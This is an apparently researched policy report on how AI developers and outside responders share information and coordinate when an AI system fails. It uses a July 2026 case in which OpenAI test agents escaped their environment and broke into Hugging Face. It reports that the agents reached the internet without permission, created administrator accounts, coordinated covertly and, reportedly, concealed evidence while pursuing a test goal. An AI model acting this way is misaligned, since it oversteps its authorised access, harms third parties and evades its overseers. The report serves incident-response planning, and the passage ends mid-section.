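# Sharing technical information with outside responders when an AI system fails

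## Who knows what when an AI system fails

When an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system does serious damage, the developer of the underlying model and outside responders usually need each other's help within hours, though they may never have spoken before. The developer is the company that trained the model and can change it, restrict it or shut it down. It holds most of the technical knowledge. The outside responders are emergency managers, government cyber agencies, the security teams of the organisations hit, and anyone else beyond the developer who must limit the harm. They control the systems and services under threat, or have the legal powers and the duty to protect the public.

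The need is greatest in a serious AI failure, in which a system's behaviour causes or threatens grave harm and the developer cannot contain it alone. One form of failure is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human oversight. A well-documented case with fairly mild consequences began at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in July 2026.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

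OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, AI agents in this test left their closed environment and reached the internet on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, shut the agents out and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but did not know whose system it was.

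OpenAI also did not know at first that the breach at Hugging Face was linked to its own systems. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their research systems, but they saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across one of OpenAI's hostnames in its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and acknowledged in that first statement that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two teams connected (OpenAI, 2026).

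The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Some timelines, such as the one in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), start the attack on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing it on other services.

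Inside OpenAI, meanwhile, different teams each knew part of what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, agent activity took down a shared internal service, and the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Speaking of what "the developer" knew is therefore a little misleading, and an outsider who phoned OpenAI on 10 July would have learned something only by reaching the right team.

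The public learned less, and later. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, did not name a developer. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 29 July, Forlini still listed when OpenAI realised its part as an open question. OpenAI published its full, dated account five weeks after its first disclosure.

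### The terms a responder will meet

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Responders therefore ask early whether the weights are secure and how many copies of the model are running. The developer may need time to answer. OpenAI reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down by 23 July, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

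An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and left to work through a task in many steps. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, so stopping one agent does not stop the model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the July incident and about 700 of them joined the attack.

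A safeguard is a filter or training measure that makes a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Developers switch some safeguards off in certain tests to see what a model can do without them. One of the two models in the July attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, but the agents in the test ran it without the usual filters. A responder therefore needs to know which safeguards were on, as well as the model's name, to judge how it will behave.

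The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Outsiders can try a publicly released model themselves, read the developer's published tests, and ask other customers what they have seen, but they depend on the developer for nearly all information about an internal model, including the fact that it exists. On 16 July, Hugging Face considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. Neither guess covered an unreleased model being tested by its own developer.

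Confusion about whether the model had been released persisted. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. The prototype had no customers, but an official who took "released" literally would start looking for customers to warn.

Hugging Face and OpenAI held different evidence about the attack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, from which it could reconstruct what the agents did on its systems. OpenAI had the transcripts, which can help explain why the agents did it. A transcript records one agent's run, including its actions and, if the developer keeps it, its chain of thought (the text a model produces while working out its next step). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a passage in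 which an agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighs that against the goal of finding a solution.

Responders rarely need all of this information in the first hours. Hazard information is the part that helps limit harm: what the system is, what it can do, what it has reached and how to stop it. In July, Hugging Face worked out much of what the agents had reached, but only OpenAI could identify the models with certainty and halt the test runs.

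### Who the outsiders are

Responders have different decisions to make, so they need different information. Regulators and independent evaluators are a separate group, the oversight bodies, which check the developer's conduct and may investigate it. Their questions can often wait until the harm has stopped.

| Outside party | What it must decide | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | Which systems to disconnect, which credentials to replace, which of its own customers to warn | The identity of the system, and where else it has put what it took |
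| Cyber agency | Whether to warn other organisations, and what signs they should look for | The developer's records and the victims' records side by side |
| Police | Whether a crime has taken place, whom to investigate, what evidence to secure | A suspect, and a clear account of what any person intended |
| Emergency manager | Whether to evacuate people, move services to manual operation or call in more help | A translation of the technical facts into physical consequences |
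| Regulator | Whether the developer broke a rule, and whether to order changes | Internal documents, unless the developer hands them over |
| Independent evaluator | Whether the developer's explanation of the behaviour holds up | Access to the model and its transcripts |

Affected organisations need information most urgently, and some of them do not know that they are affected. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would notify the owners of those services directly. Even a correct list of names can mislead readers about whose systems were breached. The agents launched part of the attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and early coverage treated Modal itself as a victim. Forlini reported that Hugging Face then amended its account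 to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The distinction matters because a platform and its customer have different things to repair.

The police had to work out whether there was anyone to pursue, and on 16 July Hugging Face could not give them a suspect. Schneier, a security specialist, later asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He also wrote that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. That scenario is less remote than it looks, because for four days after the disclosure Hugging Face had not publicly identified a source, and a government under pressure to respond might have blamed the wrong one.

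Regulators had to ask OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania release announced that 15 states were jointly demanding answers from the company, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported 27. No court has tested those figures, and the 80 incidents are not a count of successful attacks. If the figures are right, the state learned of more than 50 incidents only because it had the power to ask. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that every major laboratory has had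 the same problem and that the company has shared information with the attorney general's office.

Emergency managers do not appear in this account because the July attack did not cut off any public service or put anyone in physical danger. They would matter most if a failing system reached a hospital network or a power grid. They would also start out knowing the least about the technical facts, and the July attack provides no evidence of how they would cope.

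### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. People often use "information sharing" for every kind of contact between a developer and the outside world.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
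|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

The July case includes reporting, response and information sharing. Hugging Face's notice to law enforcement was reporting. The exchange of credentials and hostnames on 20 July was response. OpenAI's publication of lessons for the rest of the industry in August was information sharing. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July was a customer's question about its own data, which fits none of these categories, and it produced no result.

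The entry "depends on the context" is the weakest in the table. In slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST two days later, the Frontier Model Forum described response as running in two or more directions, and the events of 20 July support that description. OpenAI's message showed that its agents had held some Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, which showed that the companies were probably investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had only sent a form to a government office, it would not have received that answer unless somebody there had passed the form on to Hugging Face.

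The brief also names internal teams and affected parties as the main actors in a response, with government agencies joining in serious cases. That works when the developer can handle the incident, but in a serious AI failure outsiders have to do much of the work, so the plan needs to include them from the start.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report is not enough, because the office that receives the reports may lack the staff, procedures or authority to act on them. The forum has an interest in the matter, since its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to do the reporting, and in the same brief it argues for narrow definitions and against deadlines that assume a finished analysis. But the record of July supports this warning.

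Timing is one reason. A duty to report usually applies only once a company has recognised an incident, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Even a one-hour deadline would not have helped Hugging Face stop it. A rule that covered the earlier compromise of OpenAI's internal systems could have produced a report by 5 or 6 July, before the break-in. The forum would leave most such precursor events to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad duties bury important reports among trivial ones. Even an early report would have helped only if its reader understood that agents that had seized control of one internal service might soon reach another organisation's systems.

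The alert of 27 June is the better illustration because the information reached trained people inside the company who had access to the systems and could stop the test. They investigated, correctly identified the source, and let the test continue. An outside official given the same facts would have had less context and no way to stop the test.

A reporting duty still gives regulators a record to check and companies a reason to improve their monitoring. But acting on a report requires people who know what to do with it and can reach each other immediately. The forum therefore recommends building response capacity alongside reporting obligations by designating staff, rehearsing escalation and establishing relationships with outside parties before anyone needs them.

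## Briefings, contacts and plans agreed in advance

Before anything goes wrong, developers and responders can name people on both sides who answer at any hour, brief the responders on the system, agree on who may order which actions, prepare secure channels, and set dates for renewing these arrangements. Researchers have published several proposals that cover parts of this work, and the proposals differ mainly over who should do it.

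*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government take the lead, through an office that would write response plans, stay in regular touch with developers and alert the president's security advisers in an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, divides the work between governments and developers. It asks developers to write escalation protocols, the rules for who is told about a problem and when, and to train staff to use them. The 2024 proposal relied on reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the proposed office would now need another source of information.

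### Contacts who answer at any hour

In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, employees of an AI company see a danger to national security and do not know whom to tell. They propose a government hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. This could be a new line or an existing one, with extra staff, at the cyber agency CISA, the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI. They worry that a junior official may not know where to send the report, and that a senior one may dismiss it because the danger is not obvious, for instance if a model that greatly speeds up AI research sounds like good news.

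That hotline carries information from companies to the government. In July 2026, Hugging Face instead needed to reach a developer but did not know which one to phone, and there was more than one candidate. Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A list of contacts at one developer would therefore not have been enough. Victims need a central desk that can phone every large developer and ask whether any of its agents could be responsible. A cyber agency or the office that Wasil and colleagues propose could run it.

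Most countries also depend on developers based abroad. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors point out that Australia's emergency managers mostly don't know the people who work at AI developers, data centre operators and AI safety institutes. They want these people to meet in advance with the National Coordination Mechanism, which brings government and industry together in a crisis. They would use forums that already connect the government with infrastructure companies. This is cheaper than a new office, but it depends on foreign developers attending.

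Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend dedicated channels between developers and the authorities. They add that a company in an emergency might call on pre-vetted outside experts from government or independent organisations. The vetting is the useful part, because checking a specialist's background, conflicts of interest and confidentiality terms can take days. A company that starts these checks only when the emergency begins will probably do without the specialist.

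By late 2025, developers had said little in public about their own arrangements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a written plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and 24-hour contacts at government agencies. It also said that it had held at least one live drill in the past year and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Both companies gave this information in answers to a questionnaire, which outsiders cannot easily check.

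An on-call rotation also does little good if the person who answers is too hesitant to stop a test. OpenAI had on-call staff on 27 June 2026, and they let the test continue. According to its August report, OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

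OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if that is right, the alert would have protected Hugging Face only if someone had then stopped the test, because an alert about suspicious behaviour may not identify the target.

Hugging Face has made a similar change and now pages a responder within minutes of a severe alert, on any day of the week. Both companies set up this paging for alerts from their own monitoring. To use it to warn each other, they would need to exchange numbers that reach the same duty staff, rather than rely on a customer service queue or a general security mailbox.

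### Briefing responders on the system

A disaster in Texas shows what can happen when responders arrive without a briefing. On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the building exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded in its 2016 final report that the volunteer fire department had done no planning or response training at the plant, and that the firefighters probably did not know the fertiliser could detonate.

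The company had listed the ammonium nitrate on the chemical inventory form that federal law requires every year. But firefighters could not learn from a quantity on a form that they should keep back and clear the nearby streets. The board also found that firefighters lacked training in hazardous materials, that no proper command system was in place, and that the technical guidance on ammonium nitrate fires was limited and contradictory. A visit to the plant would not have fixed all of these problems, but 20 minutes was enough time to withdraw if the crew already knew why they should.

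Developers' published safety tests have the same weakness as the inventory form. They may describe a model's abilities accurately, yet an emergency manager who reads them may still not know what will fail in a particular town, or how soon. Wasil and colleagues suggest response plans with simple flowcharts, contact details and concrete guidance on the most important actions. These plans would follow the example of the US Department of Transportation's emergency guidebook, which firefighters consult when a vehicle carrying chemicals crashes.

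A briefing on an AI system has to be written without a full understanding of what the model might do. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, addresses this by focusing on the model's surroundings rather than its abilities and tendencies. These surroundings include where an organisation has put the system and for what purpose, what tools and connections it has, and what it has permission to do. The report also calls for organisations to work out how a failure could spread to connected systems. The people who installed the system can usually answer these questions, even if they know very little about how the model works.

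The same authors sort losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and would mean human extinction. The boundary between the first two matters most to an emergency manager, and the authors take it from the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance. They warn that without a workable definition, people will both raise false alarms and miss real warning signs. They write much less about who should phone whom, but they call for wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, along with threat models and policies on where organisations may use AI systems.

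California already requires briefings for one kind of AI system. Since 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test cars without a driver to write a "law enforcement interaction plan" for police and other emergency services in the area where the cars run. The plan must explain how to reach a remote operator, who has to be available whenever the car is operating, and how to tell whether the car is driving itself. It must also explain how to switch off the self-driving mode, move the car off the road safely, and handle an electric or hybrid vehicle after a crash. The company must review the plan at least once a year.

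Despite these plans, San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly in 2022 and 2023 that driverless cars were blocking its engines and entering emergency scenes. California's legislature responded in 2024 with Assembly Bill 1777, whose main duties apply from 1 July 2026. Companies must keep a telephone line exclusively for emergency officials and fit each car with a device for talking to a remote operator. When an official issues an electronic order to keep cars out of an area, companies must direct their fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

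The rule would be harder to copy for general AI models. A driverless-car company knows which cities its cars are in and can brief the fire departments there. The developer of a general model may not know that a customer has connected it to a hospital's booking system, so the customer has to provide part of the briefing.

### Agreeing who may order what

Grundy and Sadler list what an Australian government might ask for in an AI crisis: restrictions on access to a model, different settings, a pause or a return to an earlier version, the isolation of affected systems, or help from the companies that supply the computing power. They want officials to decide beforehand who can authorise each step and to identify what else would stop working. Shutting down a misbehaving agent is simple when it writes advertisements, but if it assigns ambulances, somebody must be ready to assign them by hand.

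They also argue that Australia should not rely on its cyber incident plan, which covers harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon causes no such harm, so the cyber plan could put the wrong minister and the wrong experts in charge. This is a good argument for that kind of harm, but the July break-in would have fitted the cyber plan well. A government could keep its cyber team in charge of such cases and add people who understand AI, which is quicker than writing a new plan.

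Open Forum presents China as the country to follow because its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese guidelines also sort incidents into four levels of severity and divide the response into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, consider the country's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped. They mostly propose preventive measures, with developers committing in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous ability. They compare this to making buildings fire-resistant, as opposed to adding fire escapes. They write less about what to do once an emergency has begun, which responders also need to know.

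In the American scenario of a runaway AI research programme, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the model weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. Their paper is vaguer about the government's legal power to do this. They acknowledge that a company with a duty to alert the government might have no duty to act. They therefore ask for "triggers", conditions that put a plan into effect, and for written agreements on what each agency does. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach among developers.

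OpenAI has promised to fill part of this gap for itself. Its August plan describes triggers graded by severity, which would include attempts by a model to get past its boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. OpenAI also promises to clarify who in the company decides to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and restore service. These measures are sensible after a summer in which separate teams each saw part of the problem. But OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it published the plan, and the plan leaves notification to be coordinated "where appropriate", so a hospital or cyber agency cannot tell from it when OpenAI would notify them.

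Plans that make sense separately can also clash. Suppose a developer plans to cancel every access key as soon as it sees an attack, while a hospital using the same service plans to keep it running in read-only mode until the night shift has copied out the medication schedule. Cancelling the keys would cut off the nurses before they could finish copying the schedule.

Such conflicts are one reason *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response, and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the filings and look for gaps and overlaps. Access to the detailed plans could be limited to the parties concerned. To discourage empty promises, companies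 might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

Companies have reasons to resist. Mengesha notes that fixed triggers reduce managers' freedom, and that badly chosen ones can destroy confidence by raising too many false alarms or let harm build up by going off too rarely. Nobody has tried the registry, so its effect on companies' behaviour is unknown. How much harm a false alarm causes depends on what it sets off, so a utility and a developer could agree on a low threshold for steps that are easy to undo, such as a one-hour pause, and a higher one for steps that would cut off an essential service.

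### Channels that work during the failure

The usual ways of contacting a developer may be unsafe while its own systems are under attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to pass messages. An intruder with administrator accounts might be able to read staff correspondence, although these findings do not show that the agents did so. Responders should not have to risk using the usual channels to find out whether they are safe.

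The contacts on each side therefore need at least one channel that does not depend on the developer's office network or login system. An ordinary telephone number on paper is a good start. The person called should ring back on a number already on the list, since a careful administrator should refuse a stranger who claims to be from an AI company's security team and asks for access to a server. Both sides also need to agree where they will put files and who can open them.

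It helps to decide in advance how to compare evidence. In July, matching stolen credentials helped link the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations. Two organisations can check for such a match without sending each other a working credential if each computes a fingerprint of the credential it holds and they compare the results. A fingerprint is a short code that is the same for identical credentials and does not reveal them.

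### A briefing sheet for an imagined service

The sheet below is for Fieldwork, Halden's service for planning repairs and setting pump timetables at 11 water utilities. The service, the developer and all the figures are invented. Halden and the utilities would fill in the sheet together, and the utilities' duty managers, the state emergency office and the cyber agency would each hold a copy.

| Line | Entry | Reason for including it |
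|---|---|---|
| What it is | Fieldwork. Up to 60 agents run at once on Halden's model H4. | People may report the problem under the name of the service or the model, and may think that there is only one agent. |
| Whom to call | Halden duty lead: number on the back, day or night. Deputy: second number. Both can suspend the service. | A contact without the power to act costs time. |
| What it can change | Pump timetables and repair orders. It can email contractors. | These are the places to look for damage. |
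| What it cannot change | Chemical dosing: no connection exists. Valves: a connection exists, but Fieldwork has no permission to use it. | An agent may get around a permission. It has a harder job with a cable that is not there. |
| Worst likely effect | Pumps stop overnight. Hill districts lose pressure after about three hours. | An emergency manager plans around hours and districts. |
| How to stop it | Utility: disconnect the gateway marked F, which takes one minute. Halden: suspend all agents, which takes up to 15 minutes. | The utility must not have to wait for the developer. |
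| What stops with it | Repair orders disappear from crews' tablets. Pumps return to the last timetable that a person approved. Two utilities need a night operator within three hours. | Disconnecting the service creates work that somebody has to do. |
| Who decides | Each utility's duty manager for that utility. Halden's duty lead for all 11. The state emergency office can ask for a shutdown but cannot order one. | Nobody should discover the limits of their authority during an argument. |
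| Warning signs | Timetable changes in the daytime, new user accounts, emails to unknown addresses. | Control-room staff may notice trouble before Halden does. |
| Where the model runs | Two data centres of one cloud company. No utility has a copy of the weights. | If Halden does not answer, the cloud company may be able to cut it off. |
| Safeguards | All filters are on for utilities. Halden switches some off in its own tests, which have no connection to the utilities. | The same model can behave differently without its filters. |
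| Evidence to keep | Copy the gateway's log before restarting it. Halden keeps transcripts for 90 days. | A hurried repair can destroy the record of what happened. |
| Not known | Nobody has tested what the agents do when a task stays blocked for more than a day. | Responders should know which statements rest on tests and which do not. |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or sooner if an entry changes. | A reader must be able to spot an old sheet. |

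The line on what Fieldwork cannot change needs the most care. In OpenAI's July tests, agents with no direct internet access reached the internet through an internal software service. Someone writing a sheet for those tests in June might have written "cannot reach the internet" in good faith. Whoever writes a sheet should therefore state what enforces each limit, and responders should place the least trust in limits that rely only on software the agents can reach.

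A sheet like this would not have warned Hugging Face, which was not a customer and had no reason to keep a briefing on the test. For internal tests, developers could file a more general sheet with a cyber agency, giving the duty contact and the procedure for stopping all tests of a certain kind. The sheet would not need to name or describe the unreleased model.

### Keeping the briefing current

Developers replace their models every few months and adjust them even more often, so a briefing may be out of date by the time responders need it. An outdated one can be worse than none if it lists a disconnected phone number or describes a safeguard that no longer exists.

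Much of the Fieldwork sheet would still apply after a change of model, however. The gateway is in the same place, the hill districts still lose pressure after three hours, and the same two utilities have nobody on duty at night. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by the type of work, agent or task, which would let it write a stop procedure that does not depend on a model's name. The contacts go out of date fastest, but a monthly test call can check them in minutes.

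A new model can still make an unchanged entry wrong. If the new version is better at finding software flaws, the permissions that contained the old one may no longer be enough. The two sides should therefore agree that, in addition to scheduled reviews, the developer will confirm or correct the sheet before introducing a new model family, tool or permission, or removing a safeguard. Minor updates can wait for the next scheduled review. California's rule for driverless cars similarly requires changes as needed and a review at least once a year, but a year is too long for a service whose model may change several times between reviews.

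Briefing sheets cost money to maintain and are easy to neglect. Mengesha warns that monitoring of warning indicators declines into occasional check-ins when nobody funds it, and the same could happen to the upkeep of briefing sheets. Wasil and colleagues also propose that the government run regular drills, which tend to expose wrong phone numbers and missing staff. Between drills, an expiry date on each sheet gives its holder a reason to call the developer when the sheet is out of date, and makes the developer more likely to answer.

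## When a developer should notify outsiders

Contact lists and briefing sheets help only if someone at the developer decides to use them. Someone first has to notice an anomaly, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it, and someone has to judge how serious it is. If the facts meet a threshold, which may come from a law, a contract or the company's own policy, the developer must tell a named recipient within a set time.

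A short notification deadline doesn't help if the process fails before the deadline takes effect. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026 saw nothing to report, so no deadline would have started.

Severity is hard to judge because the person on duty rarely has all the facts. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts addresses this by making a pause the default. A similar default would work for notifying outsiders. If staff could not show within a set time that an agent had stayed inside the company's own systems, they would phone the organisation it might have reached. OpenAI's August plan does not include such a rule.

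### When the clock starts

A 72-hour deadline can fall on very different dates depending on whether the clock starts when the event happens, when the developer has good reason to suspect its model, or when the developer finishes investigating. The table applies each starting point to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Clock starts with | Date in 2026 | 72 hours later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 11 July, when the break-in began | 14 July | The deadline passes before OpenAI knows that its agents are involved |
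| Good reason to suspect | 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | 23 July | The developer can comply, and the victim still has use for the information |
| A finished investigation | 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report | 29 August | The notice comes too late to help anyone limit the harm |

If the notification deadline ran from the event itself, developers would have a reason to improve their monitoring, but they would also be liable for missing deadlines they did not know about. Running it from confirmation gives the slowest investigators the most time. Running it from suspicion avoids both problems, as long as the rule defines how much suspicion is enough. Two of the state laws below use "reasonable belief", which depends on the facts the developer had, and a regulator can check those afterwards in the developer's records.

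OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public a day later, so it moved faster than a 72-hour rule would have required. The delay came earlier, before anyone at the company had connected the agents with the break-in.

The relevant facts may also be spread across several teams, as they were at OpenAI. The definitions in the state laws do not settle whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A developer can reduce the problem by naming one duty officer who receives every serious alert and has the authority to start the notification period.

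### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The safety and security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadlines in days. Signing the code is optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives the start date of the Commission's enforcement powers as 2 August 2026, which was about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

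Under the code, a developer has two days from learning that its model was involved in an incident to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Allowing more time for a death than for an outage looks odd, because the cause of either can spread while staff are still writing the report. After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

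Three US states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, but large developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

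All three laws cover "frontier" models, which are models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.
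- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
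| Clock starts | Awareness of the model's involvement | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
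| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Internal models | Doubtful if the model has never been on the EU market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near misses | No | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception |

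New York's law has two possible starting points for the notification deadline, joined by "or", and does not specify which applies when they fall on different days. A developer that wanted more time could argue for the later one. The Illinois law avoids this argument by using only reasonable belief as the starting point.

The fines in the state laws apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to report.

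The states also give regulators some advance knowledge of internal models. Large developers must send regulators summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public can report incidents too. In principle, Hugging Face could have used California's channel in July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. But California doesn't have to review reports from the public, as it does those from developers.

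### Where these duties fall short

The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met most of the state definitions, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. A regulator could argue that it met the definition based on deception. The Indian Express reports that the agents worked out how to cover up evidence of their actions, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that settles such questions only after an incident will lose time, so its lawyers and engineers should work through a few cases beforehand.

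The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already caused death or bodily injury. Read literally, the rule does not cover an agent that is about to hurt someone for the first time, unless the agent has also deceived its developer in the way the laws describe. A court might read the rule more broadly, but a developer should not wait for a ruling before reporting the danger.

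A further weakness is that all of the duties in the table are owed to public authorities, and none requires the developer to tell the organisation under attack. The state offices may share reports with other parts of government, subject to confidentiality rules, but the laws do not direct them to share reports with a company such as Hugging Face. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a developer to notify victims, and all three state laws leave such duties in place. Affected organisations can be sure of timely notice only if the developer promises it in a contract or in its own policy.

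The developer has to decide which authority is "appropriate" to receive the 24-hour notice. It may be the local police, but the developer should not assume that calling them also satisfies its duty to report to the state office.

### The bills in Congress

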